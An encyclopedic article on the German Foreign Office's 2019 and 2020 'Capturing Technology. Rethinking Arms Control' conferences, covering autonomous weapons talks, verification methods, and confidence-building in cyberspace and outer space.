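# The German Foreign Office's 2020 Conference "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control"

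## How the conference came about and how it was run

"2020. Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control" was an international conference on new military technologies and their consequences for arms control. The German Federal Foreign Office held it online on 5 and 6 November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 1,000 people registered. Experts met in four parallel working sessions on the first day, and the foreign ministers of Germany, the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden opened the main conference on the second. An earlier conference of the same name had brought about 450 people to Berlin in March 2019.

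### Arms control and the strain from new technologies

Arms control covers the agreements and practices by which states limit weapons or their use, or make military activity more transparent and predictable. A well-known case is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, described in the German government's yearly disarmament report to parliament, the *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2019* (Bundesregierung 2020). The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to cap their tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters so that neither side could launch a surprise attack. Each state handed over detailed figures on its weapons and let foreign inspectors check the figures on site. Diplomats call this way of checking commitments "verification".

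A confidence-building measure, such as sharing information or giving notice of exercises, reduces mistrust without limiting weapons. The Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), consists mostly of such measures. Governments send one another yearly data on their forces and announce certain military activities in advance. They also accept inspections, so in practice confidence-building and verification overlap.

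All of this suits objects that an inspector can see and count. *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020), a Metis study from the Bundeswehr University Munich, argues that arms control has worked largely because states could verify limits on countable hardware, and that several new technologies do not fit that method. Two drones may look identical even though only one carries software that lets it pick its own targets, and the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Heiko Maas, then the German foreign minister, asked in 2019 what disarmament could mean when the dangerous object is only a piece of code that anyone can copy and send around the world.

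Much of the new technology is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Rethinking arms control*, an account of the 2020 conference from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, points out that private companies rather than military laboratories now develop much of it, and that firms export many drone parts as ordinary commercial goods. Export officials therefore have to stop the military use without stifling civilian trade. Project Ploughshares adds that states have long dealt with dual-use materials in controlling biological and chemical weapons, and have some useful if imperfect tools for it.

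The researcher Sibylle Bauer (2020) warned in *New technologies and armament* that technology leaves people less time to decide and may create an "illusion of human control". Somebody would still be formally in charge, but without the minutes needed to judge what a machine reports. Maas (2020), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, went further, saying that new missiles, above all hypersonic ones (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound), had cut reaction times "to close to zero". That overstates the change, since long-range ballistic missiles have exceeded that speed for decades. The new missiles differ mainly in being able to manoeuvre on the way, making their target harder to predict.

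Some of the trouble had little to do with software or artificial intelligence. Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty on conventional forces in 2007. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow had given up a class of land-based missiles, ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile that breached it.

### The first conference, March 2019

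The Foreign Office held the first conference at its building in Berlin on 15 March 2019. According to the German government, the 450 guests came from industry, business, the armed forces and diplomacy. The organisers explained the conference's purpose by saying that there "might be a need" to adapt existing arms control to the new weapons, as quoted by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that took part.

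In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, Maas (2019) began with Fritz Haber, the chemist whose synthesis of ammonia made mass-produced fertiliser possible and who also helped the German army use poison gas in the First World War. States prohibited such gas only in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. Maas feared the same delay with new technologies. He thought stopping technological development would be fatal for a high-tech exporting country, but he wanted rules in place before the damage was done. He then named four areas in which Germany was prepared to go ahead.

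**Autonomous weapon systems** are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Maas wanted states to adopt the principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons, as a step towards a worldwide ban on fully autonomous ones. He saw them as an attack on human dignity. There were also practical reasons: an enemy can manipulate them, they can miscalculate, and two automated forces might escalate into a "flash war" before anyone intervened. The forum for this was the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (below, the CCW expert group), which meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Germany and France stood between two camps there. In an interview for Liechtenstein (2019), *Regulating new military technologies*, the political scientist Frank Sauer counted 28 states that wanted an immediate ban by treaty,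 while the United States, Russia, Israel and Australia were among those that opposed one.

Armed groups in the Middle East already had short-range missiles, Iran and North Korea were extending the range of theirs, and Russia had announced that its first Avangard hypersonic systems would enter service that year. Maas proposed an international dialogue on missile technology and its spread that would rely mainly on the experts at the conference.

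On cyberspace, Maas suggested starting from what every government has an interest in protecting, such as world trade, banking and payment systems, and civil aviation, and working from there towards universal norms of behaviour. He saw no need for a new forum, because the UN and the OSCE already had suitable processes. They lacked political will. Liechtenstein notes that the OSCE was the only organisation to have agreed politically binding confidence-building measures for cyberspace.

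The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, entered into force in 1975, long before today's biotechnology existed. Germany would work for a permanent body of scientists and other experts under the convention to identify risks and advise states on them.

Maas sought a prohibition only for autonomous weapons. He proposed talks on missiles, norms for cyberspace, and expert advice on biotechnology. These less ambitious proposals probably reflect how little the major military powers were ready to accept.

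On the same day Maas issued a joint declaration with the Swedish foreign minister, Margot Wallström, and the Dutch foreign minister, Stef Blok. Jaura (2019), in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons*, quotes it at length. The three promised to strengthen the existing biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear agreements, and urged Russia to return to "complete and verifiable compliance" with the INF Treaty before August. On new technologies they asked for:

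- an analysis of the good and bad effects of new technologies, and of where states need new rules or new arms control agreements
- a shared understanding of how such technologies may change warfare and global security
- closer cooperation against the uncontrolled spread of weapons, both existing and new
- full respect for existing international law in developing and using any weapon
- more dialogue with science, research and industry, to encourage ethical standards.

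Most of this is study and discussion, and the point on international law restates a duty states already had. The passages Jaura quotes contain no ban on fully autonomous weapons, although Maas had called for one that morning. The only deadline in them is for Russia, which missed it.

### The Missile Dialogue Initiative

The proposal on missiles led within seven months to the Missile Dialogue Initiative, a lasting international network of experts and officials on missile technology and its control. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, began it as a three-year project with support from the German Foreign Office, according to the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna that sent two people to the first meeting.

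That meeting took place at the ministry in Berlin on 18 October 2019. In his opening speech, Maas welcomed Chinese, Russian, Indian, Pakistani, European, American and Middle Eastern perspectives, and hoped that the network would become a "clearing house" for ideas (*Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the opening*, 2019). He argued that the international order had a blind spot for missiles and that existing agreements still reflected a world of two blocs. He promised that the meetings would not be held behind closed doors and that Germany would share the results. The advisory board included Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German diplomat, and Katarzyna Kubiak of the European Leadership Network (*ELN at the Missile Dialogue Initiative*, 2019).

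The network could analyse and propose, but it had no mandate to negotiate. Its members met again in September 2020. Maas (2020) admitted to them in *Video message by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the Conference* that a year earlier nobody had known whether the project would take off, and he cited the long list of high-level participants as proof that it had. Attendance is limited evidence of success, and Maas described the network's work in the same message as "groundwork" for a new architecture of arms control.

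### Preparing and holding the 2020 conference

The first conference also led the Foreign Office to set up a continuing series of workshops in which officials, researchers, companies and civil society groups were to develop ideas for future arms control. According to the German government's *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2020* (2021), the Foreign Office used such workshops during 2020 to prepare the topics of the second conference.

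The ministry had planned to hold the conference in Berlin again. In April 2020 the government's calendar still listed it there for 6 November, and Reaching Critical Will's *Capturing technology and rethinking arms control* (2020), an event notice from a disarmament group, gave the same place and date. The event then moved online because of the pandemic. Maas spoke from home, where he was in quarantine after contact with an infected person.

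The main conference took place in the second half of 2020, when Germany held the rotating six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, and could shape its agenda. The conference dealt with the effects of artificial intelligence, hypersonic missiles and cyber operations on security and arms control, with particular attention to what the EU could do. It was held three days after the US presidential election, while the result was still open.

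The working sessions on 5 November covered military uses of AI, trust in cyberspace and outer space, new technology for verification, and the role of industry, science and civil society. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ran the session on AI, reported that more than 200 people attended it. SIPRI also made a short film on the same issues, which the organisers showed at the opening of the conference.

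Accounts of the conference differ on its format and dates. Maas called it a "hybrid conference", which normally means that some people attend in person, but the Bundesregierung told parliament that it was purely virtual, and SIPRI and Project Ploughshares also describe it as virtual. The government wrote its report months later, knowing how the event had gone, so "virtual" is the safer word. The government's report also includes the four sessions in the conference of 6 November, whereas Project Ploughshares and the Secure World Foundation (SWF 2020), whose Washington director spoke in the session on trust, date the experts' workshop to 5 November.

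The government counted 1,000 registered participants. Graef and Kütt write in *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office* that more than 1,000 people joined the discussion, but they may be using the same registrations. How many people watched, and for how long, is unknown.

### Partners and speakers

Six institutes worked with the Foreign Office as thematic partners:

- SIPRI
- the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva
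- the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH)
- IISS
- the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank
- the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris.

At least three of the conference's partners ran programmes with German government money. The government supported IISS's Missile Dialogue Initiative and UNIDIR's work on security and technology, and the Foreign Office gave IFSH almost €4 million for a project on arms control and new technologies that ran from 2019 to 2022. IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021) calls it the largest project yet funded in German arms control research. The ministry thus drew on experts whose work it was already paying for, which is no reason to doubt their competence. However, most of the published descriptions of the conference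 come from the ministry or its partners.

The known speakers and moderators are these:

| Part of the event | Person or organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Main conference | Heiko Maas | German foreign minister and host |
| Main conference | Foreign ministers of the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden | Opened the conference with Maas |
| Main conference | Izumi Nakamitsu, UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs | Sent a video message |
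| Main conference | Alexey Arbatov, Russian Academy of Sciences | Expert speaker |
| Session on military AI | Netta Goussac, SIPRI | Moderator |
| Session on military AI | Chair of the CCW expert group | Speaker |
| Session on military AI | Experts from the International Committee of the Red Cross, NATO, Airbus, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Future of Life Institute and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | Speakers |
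| Session on verification | Moritz Kütt and Alexander Graef, IFSH | Organisers and moderators |
| Session on trust | Victoria Samson, Secure World Foundation | Panel speaker |

The list is certainly incomplete. Searches found neither the 2020 programme nor the conference reader, a volume of background papers to which SIPRI contributed a text on its session. The names therefore come from participants and partner institutes, each of which mentions mainly its own people. A reading list from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium includes a "Conference Reader, November 2020" but does not name the conference, so this reader may be from a different event.

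## The session on military uses of AI

SIPRI called its session "The Military Use of Artificial Intelligence: Artificial and Real Challenges for Arms Control". The German government described the more than 200 participants as experts from diplomacy, industry, science and civil society. The moderator, Netta Goussac, is a lawyer who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) until 2020 and had taken part in the CCW expert group since 2017.

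The speakers' interests differed widely. Airbus builds combat aircraft. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, campaign against autonomous weapons.

The speakers also included the chair of the CCW expert group, whom SIPRI does not name. The chair was probably Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists him as chair on 21 September 2020. Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia had led the group earlier in the year.

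No public record of the debate has been found. SIPRI published two reports before the conference that show how its researchers approached the subject, but they do not record what the speakers said.

### Familiar tools and new ones

The session dealt with humanitarian and strategic risks. Participants were to discuss how far familiar arms control tools could address them, and what new approaches might make the development, spread and use of military AI more responsible.

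Humanitarian risks concern the people a war harms. *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of biased surveillance software that leads a commander to select the wrong targets. The report also describes a strategic risk, one that concerns relations between armed powers, in which the United States and China, each anxious about the other's progress, spiral into adopting uses of AI that European governments consider unethical. Bauer feared that the race for speed could cause a nuclear accident or unintended escalation.

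Some existing tools need little change. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to any weapon, however new. Export control offers another model, the "catch-all" rule, which lets officials stop a sale if they know or suspect that the buyer intends a forbidden use, even when the product is on no control list. Bauer suggested that states might agree on similar controls for autonomous weapons beyond any human control. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, also considers technical controls and a standard way of certifying military AI.

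Limits on what a weapon may do are a harder case, because they are worth little if nobody can check them.

### Why a targeting function is harder to check than a missile

A hypothetical treaty allows each side 100 missile launchers. Both sides declare where theirs are, inspectors visit and count them, and satellites monitor the bases between visits. A government that wants a secret 101st launcher needs a factory, a crew and somewhere to hide it, and any of these may reveal it.

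A treaty on armed drones might allow them to find and propose targets but require a person to approve every strike. Inspectors could confirm that a base held the declared number of drones, but this would not show whether the drones could strike without approval, because that function would be in the software. The owner would have a good military reason to refuse to show them the software, since anyone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

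Even if the owner agrees, inspectors cannot learn from the code why a system built with machine learning reacts as it does, and its own engineers may be unable to explain it. The inspectors therefore have to test the system. Boulanin and colleagues, writing about governments' reviews of their own weapons, point out that such tests are expensive and cannot reproduce everything that happens on a battlefield.

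At a German online forum in April 2020, Anja Dahlmann, who coordinated an international research panel on autonomous weapons, called changes after verification the main challenge (Geyer and Acheson, 2020, *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum*). The owner of a fleet of drones could install different software on all of them the day after they pass inspection. A violation would also not be obvious in wartime, because a strike looks the same from the outside whether or not an operator approved it.

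Civilian use makes military AI even harder to limit. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who studied how states can hide military activity behind civilian activity. Restraint is harder when the two are difficult to tell apart and when a technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. Both conditions apply far more to image recognition than to missiles.

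Dahlmann suggested that verification could examine how people and machines work together at several stages of a weapon's life. Inspectors might, for instance, watch an exercise to see whether the control station waits for an operator's approval. This could catch an army that trains without requiring that approval, but it would probably miss one that keeps a second version of the software for wartime.

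### Could the EU lead the way?

Boulanin and colleagues wrote *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* as a resource for Germany's EU presidency, with funding from the German Foreign Office. They used documents, interviews and a two-day online workshop in September 2020, and concluded that EU members should develop common principles for military AI.

A few EU governments had been active in the Geneva talks but unable to influence American or Chinese policy, and the report argues that a united EU would carry more weight. Common standards would also help European forces work together. No EU country can match American or Chinese military spending alone, so countries have to develop expensive systems jointly, as France, Germany and Spain are doing with the Future Combat Air System. Partners in such projects need to agree on what the AI in their systems may do.

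The practical case is convincing, but the case for more influence abroad is weaker because the report gives no example of Washington or Beijing changing a weapons policy in response to a united EU. The report also describes the United States and China as both racing ahead, although its figures are more mixed. Large American software firms spent $77.4 billion on research and development in 2018. Chinese firms spent $11.8 billion, only slightly more than the $10.1 billion spent in the EU, though they raised far more venture capital.

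Only three EU governments had a national strategy on military AI, according to the European Defence Agency (EDA), which coordinates joint defence projects, and only France had published its strategy. All 27 EU members are also bound by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. SIPRI found that only 11 of them had a formal review procedure, and that detailed public information was available for only five.

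AI complicates these reviews for much the same reasons that it complicates verification. A state must review a weapon again after modifying it, but nobody has settled which software changes count as modifications. If a system keeps learning after activation, its review may be out of date as soon as soldiers use it. The reviewer must also be satisfied that a commander relying on the system can still make the judgements the law requires in each situation.

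On ethics, Boulanin and colleagues found agreement that humans must stay in control, but no agreement on how. The Netherlands would deploy lethal autonomous weapons only under "Meaningful Human Control". Germany told the CCW expert group that a weapon's algorithms must not risk overriding a human command to switch it off. By itself, this requirement would permit a weapon that picks its own targets as long as someone can stop it.

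The report proposes separate expert discussions on law, ethics and technical safety. These could start from the European Commission's work on civilian AI, which called for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The civilian rules would need adapting, since an enemy will deliberately look for a military system's weaknesses. The main recommendations are these:

| Who should act | What the report recommends |
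|---|---|
| EU member states | Publish national strategies or summaries of them, and have the EDA set up a group of national experts to adapt the civilian AI guidelines to military use |
| Council of the EU | Hold special meetings of its working groups on humanitarian law, ethical and safety principles, and human control |
| European Defence Agency | Involve universities, think tanks and civil society as well as industry |
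| European Commission | Fund research on ethical design, on making military AI easier to understand, and on a European framework for testing it |
| European Parliament | Debate the legal and ethical questions in public |

Most of this is discussion, research and openness. The European Parliament's record suggests that conditions on funding work better than declarations. In 2018 it called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but this had little effect on how EU governments negotiated in Geneva. A year later, its members agreed to approve the budget of the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, only if none of the money went to developing such weapons.

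At the main conference, the five ministers asked for an EU process on the responsible military use of new technologies. Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between European armies, still found no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, in the EU or internationally.

### Responsible research and innovation

SIPRI's other report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020), concerns the people who develop AI, many of whom do not work for the military. It discusses responsible research and innovation, an approach the UN Secretary-General recommended in 2018. Developers who follow it try to foresee the harm their work might do and change course while that is still easy.

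Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* summarises the argument that the risk of misuse begins before anyone decides to build a system and continues through its design, deployment and spread. A treaty on finished weapons would apply only to the later stages.

The report recommends building on existing export controls and on the principles for responsible AI that companies and research bodies have adopted. Export controls have led many firms and universities to check who wants their technology and for what. A laboratory working on software that tracks people through a crowd might, for example, consider military misuse before publishing the code, and look more closely at a foreign partner who asks for help with it.

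This approach does not need inspectors, and it reaches civilian developers whom arms control treaties barely cover. But much of it is voluntary, and a government that wants an autonomous weapon can hire people willing to build one. Export controls are legally binding but hard to apply to software. Bauer noted that the growth of electronic transfers calls for fundamental changes in how officials enforce these controls.

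SIPRI kept working on the idea in a joint initiative on responsible innovation with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, with activities from 2022 to 2025. SIPRI's resulting report deals with the dangers that civilian AI could pose to international peace.

### The autonomous weapons talks in 2020 and since

The CCW expert group had been meeting since 2017, after three years of informal talks. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, under which humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states should carry out the required legal reviews. States must also consider the human role throughout a weapon's life. The CCW's members gave themselves until their review conference in December 2021 to work out a "normative and operational framework", without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

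The German government told parliament that the principles include a requirement for sufficient human control. This reading is generous, since governments still disagreed on that point. Chile's representative, Pamela Moraga, called the principles "minimum common denominators".

She was speaking at the online forum that Germany held on 1 and 2 April 2020 to keep the talks going during the pandemic. The German government counted 320 participants, including representatives of 65 CCW member states, while Geyer and Acheson report more than 300 registrations from 70 countries. Both work for a peace organisation that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and they openly criticise some speakers, but their account is the most detailed one available.

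Maas opened the forum by saying that letting machines decide over life and death would cross a "red line". Karl Chang of the US Department of Defense opposed any new standard on human control and argued that autonomous technology might protect civilians. David Walker of the British defence ministry thought that existing law had no gaps and that a treaty would be "applying prohibitions to a concept". Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School presented elements for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that are inherently morally or legally unacceptable.

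Two organisations that later joined SIPRI's session also spoke in April. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC wanted internationally agreed limits, and listed three kinds of constraint:

- on a weapon's targets and tasks
- on where and for how long it operates
- on how far people can supervise it and step in.

Florian Keisinger of Airbus described how difficult it is to make the Future Combat Air System technologically superior while keeping it fully under human control. Their organisations may have argued along similar lines in November, but nothing published confirms it.

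Moraga also objected to a request by Kārkliņš, then still chair, that governments report how they applied the guiding principles at home. She warned that this would tilt the debate towards states developing autonomous weapons and away from those that wanted to prohibit them.

The pandemic then disrupted the formal talks. The expert group cancelled its June meeting and met from 21 to 25 September, with some delegates in Geneva and others online. Russia boycotted the meeting because of this format. According to SIPRI's yearbook, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela had also criticised proposals for online meetings, and critics cited time differences and unequal technical capacity. The German government saw growing agreement in September on the role humans must play, but the group works by consensus, so agreement without Russia counted for less. The next meeting was due on 2 to 6 November, as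 Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* records, but the pandemic forced another postponement. SIPRI's session took place in the week when the diplomats had been due to negotiate in Geneva.

As of late 2026 there is still no treaty and, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, no mandate to negotiate a binding one. The review conference of December 2021 ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The expert group later agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, without settling its legal status, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted more than 70 states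 ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, with the United States expected to oppose treaty negotiations, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Russia blocked such negotiations, and the convention's 128 member states will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The diplomats settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny in *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

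## The sessions on verification, on trust in cyberspace and space, and on industry

In the session on verification, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Graef of IFSH asked how new technology could help states check on one another, whereas SIPRI's session treated military AI mainly as a problem for arms control. According to IFSH, about 60 people from various countries took part, far fewer than in the session on AI. Graef and Kütt write that the experts discussed commercial satellite images, crowd-sourced analysis of monitoring data, and open-source software, but they do not report what anyone said about these tools.

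### Satellite images anyone can buy

Governments with their own spy satellites long had a large advantage in checking compliance with treaties, but companies now sell detailed satellite images to other governments, research institutes and campaign groups. Graef returned to the subject a year later at a webinar, which VCDNP's *New Tools for Transparency, Verification, and Confidence Building* (2021) summarises. Veronika Bedenko of the Open Nuclear Network spoke there of a democratisation of verification and said she considered unequal access to information one of the most important risks to security.

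After the INF Treaty ended, the German Foreign Office wanted to know whether anyone could still monitor the Russian missiles the treaty had banned. Kütt was already working on this question, and his team developed a geographic method based on satellite data, which IFSH planned to publish in late 2021.

Suppose, as a simplified example of such monitoring, that Russia promised to keep its truck-mounted launchers for these missiles out of a certain region. Each launcher needs a garage, guards and roads with wide bends, so analysts would first list the bases with these features and then buy pictures of them every week. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide fills 24 pixels by 6, enough to recognise a large vehicle but not to read its markings. New garages long enough for a launcher, or a second fence, would add to the suspicion that launchers were there.

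The pictures would not show what is inside a garage, and a launcher could leave and return between two satellite passes. The pictures also could not show a missile's range, which was the point in dispute under the INF Treaty. Russia maintained that its missile's range was below the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. Someone who buys a satellite picture can only publish it and hope for an explanation, whereas treaty inspectors can demand one on the spot.

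The Treaty on Open Skies is an older way of sharing pictures. It lets its members fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors. Graef explained at the webinar that all members can obtain the data from a flight. When the United States moved to leave the treaty, he and Kütt built a website showing how many flights each country was entitled to. Graef used the figures to argue that the treaty still built trust.

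### Crowd-sourcing and open-source software

More pictures are of little use unless people examine them. Crowd-sourcing divides this work among many volunteers, usually by cutting an area into small tiles and asking a simple question about each, such as whether it contains a large truck.

An area of 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland, contains 100,000 tiles of one square kilometre. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each tile needs about 35 working days to check them all. A thousand volunteers sharing the work at the same speed could check every tile five times in under an hour and a half. If each volunteer misses a launcher one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the five who see it will miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If each volunteer wrongly flags one empty tile in twenty, majorities will flag about 120 empty tiles, which an expert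 can check in an afternoon.

The weak point is the assumption that volunteers' judgments are independent. Good camouflage will fool most of them in the same way, and a government with something to hide could enrol volunteers of its own. Crowd-sourcing is therefore more useful for helping experts decide where to look than for proving a violation. It also can't use secret images, because no government will show them to thousands of strangers.

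Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, helps with a different problem, which is whether both sides can trust the inspectors' equipment. One example is a device that checks whether an object is a nuclear warhead. The owner will not let inspectors see the detailed radiation measurements, because these could reveal the design, so the device compares them with a stored reference and shows only a green or red light. The owner worries that the program secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors worry that it always shows green.

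If the code is open, both sides can read it and build the program themselves. They can then compare its hash, a short string of characters that changes when anyone alters the program, with the hash of the program in the device. Matching hashes do not rule out a hidden chip that feeds the program false data. The reference also has to come from a real warhead. Kütt began a separate research project on authenticating warheads in March 2021.

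Hashes can also help inspectors keep track of warheads. At the 2021 webinar, William Moon, who had managed American nuclear security programmes in Russia and elsewhere, presented a system that gives each warhead a "passport" made of hash codes. According to VCDNP, the codes contain no current data about the warhead and do not disrupt its storage or transport.

Two governments can agree to publish the code of an inspection device because it gives neither a military advantage. Publishing that code does not solve the problem of an armed drone whose owner refuses to show its targeting software.

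### Trust in cyberspace

UNIDIR and the Foreign Office held the session on trust as a round table of experts from different sectors. According to Secure World Foundation's *SWF Participates in Conference & Workshop on Capturing Technology* (2020), the experts discussed how new technologies are changing trust and the tools for building it, such as norms of behaviour. These norms are shared expectations of how states should act, usually without legal force. Victoria Samson of the foundation is the only speaker whose name is public, and her remarks have not been published.

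EU Cyber Direct's *Cyber Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, a blog post that refers to the conference, explains why trust is hard to build in cyberspace. Cyber tools are difficult to see or count, so governments cannot easily judge what others have. The number of actors is growing and includes criminals who use commercially available tools, which makes it easier to blame the wrong state. Spying and attack are also hard to tell apart. A government that finds an intruder in a power company's network may not know whether the intruder is copying documents or preparing to cut off the electricity.

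A confidence-building measure in cyberspace can be as simple as having the phone number of a responsible official in another government. The OSCE had agreed on 16 measures for cyberspace, mainly to improve communication between governments, and the German government reported that 52 states were gradually implementing them. A call might prevent a mistaken retaliation, but it cannot stop a deliberate attack, and the official who answers may lie.

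EU Cyber Direct acknowledges the paradox that states need such measures most when relations are bad, which is also when they are least willing to carry them out. Its counterexample is the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal intellectual property by cyber means, although their relations were worsening. The agreement restricted this behaviour but not either country's cyber tools. The post credits it with a "positive ripple effect globally" but offers no evidence on how well either side kept the promise.

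Germany relied on sanctions as well as trust. In July and October 2020 the EU imposed its first two rounds of sanctions over cyberattacks, freezing assets and banning entry. They covered six people and four organisations from Russia, China and North Korea, including those the EU held responsible for the attack on the German parliament.

At the UN, Germany argued that international law applies in cyberspace and wanted the existing norms to be stronger and more specific. Two UN groups were working on cyber security, one with 25 government experts and one open to all member states. In autumn 2020 the General Assembly decided to set up another open group with a five-year mandate, while a coalition that included every EU member proposed a separate programme of action.

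### Why Germany preferred rules of behaviour in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from stationing weapons of mass destruction in space but sets few limits on other weapons there. Russia and China wanted to close this gap with a treaty that would ban placing any weapons in space, which they had proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Germany and its Western partners disagreed with the method.

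Their main objection was that nearly any object in space can serve as a weapon. A satellite that repairs or refuels others must be able to approach them, and some craft can also remove a dead satellite by steering it into a controlled crash. The same craft could disable an enemy's working satellite. A ban on weapons would therefore have to forbid useful service craft or leave a large loophole, and nobody could reliably check which kind of craft was in orbit. Missiles fired from the ground also threaten satellites, and China, the United States and India had already shown that they could shoot satellites down this way.

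The Bundesregierung wanted to prohibit dangerous actions instead, whatever object a state used for them. It gave these examples:

- a ban on harmful interference with other states' satellites
- a ban on deliberately creating long-lasting debris
- a requirement to obtain permission before approaching a foreign satellite.

Radars and telescopes can observe a close approach or a cloud of debris, so at least two of these rules are easier to verify than a ban on objects. Jamming and hacking are harder to trace. In July 2020 the Russian satellite Kosmos 2543 released an object at high speed, and the German government thought the object might be suitable for hitting other satellites. A weapons ban would have left diplomats arguing about what the object was, while a rule of behaviour would let them argue about whether the release was dangerous, once they had agreed on safe speeds and distances.

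The drawback of this approach is that states may keep building and storing anti-satellite weapons. A missile test that hits nothing and leaves no debris would not break any of the rules above. The German government was a party to the dispute, and its report to parliament includes no Russian or Chinese reply.

One of the conference's preparatory workshops dealt at length with the tension between military uses of space and arms control. Outside the conference, Germany supported a British initiative at the UN for norms of responsible behaviour in space. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by a large majority in December 2020, asking states to identify threats to space systems and suggest ways of reducing them, for a report by the Secretary-General. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted this new approach among the year's progress, though at that stage states had only been asked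 for their views.

### Industry, science and civil society

Almost nothing is public about the session on involving industry, science and civil society in arms control. The German government gives its topic but no host, speakers or results. SIPRI names Carnegie, IISS and the Foundation for Strategic Research among the conference's partners, and none of the three appears as host of any other session. One of them, or the ministry, may have hosted this one.

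A session on industry made sense because private firms develop much of the new technology. Project Ploughshares' *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*, an account of another meeting, concludes that companies and civil society have to help find solutions. In some countries the armed forces are also working more closely with private firms. Project Ploughshares cites the researcher Elsa Kania, who found that China had studied the American defence industry when it drew up its strategy for combining military and civilian technology.

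Firms and researchers can supply information that governments lack. Satellite companies photograph military bases, exporters know their customers, and software companies are often the first to notice an attack. At IFSH, Jantje Silomon studied "bottom-up" initiatives in which people outside government find flaws in computer systems, warn the users and help fix the flaws. This can work as a kind of arms control, because an attack tool built around a particular flaw stops working on every repaired system, without a treaty or the need to identify the attacker. But defenders find only some of the flaws, and governments may keep others secret for their own use. IFSH gives the example of US government agencies that did not know attackers had compromised SolarWinds, one of their suppliers.

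Noah Mayhew, a researcher at the VCDNP, wanted to bring companies and developers into discussions with officials, the military and civil society. One aim was a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear facilities and the systems that control nuclear weapons, according to VCDNP's *The Future of Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*. Companies could explain how such attacks work and which systems are vulnerable. It is harder to decide whether they should also accept obligations, since a firm may lose business by refusing a customer or reporting a flaw in its product.

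### Agreement on the tools, doubt about political will

According to Project Ploughshares, participants in the 5 November workshop agreed that transparency, trust-building and verification were still important. Some doubted, however, that there was enough political will to make all actors show restraint.

Project Ploughshares had a similar complaint about verification. Satellite images and other open sources were already available, but governments were slow to act on the information and rarely did so on their own initiative, which better tools cannot make up for.

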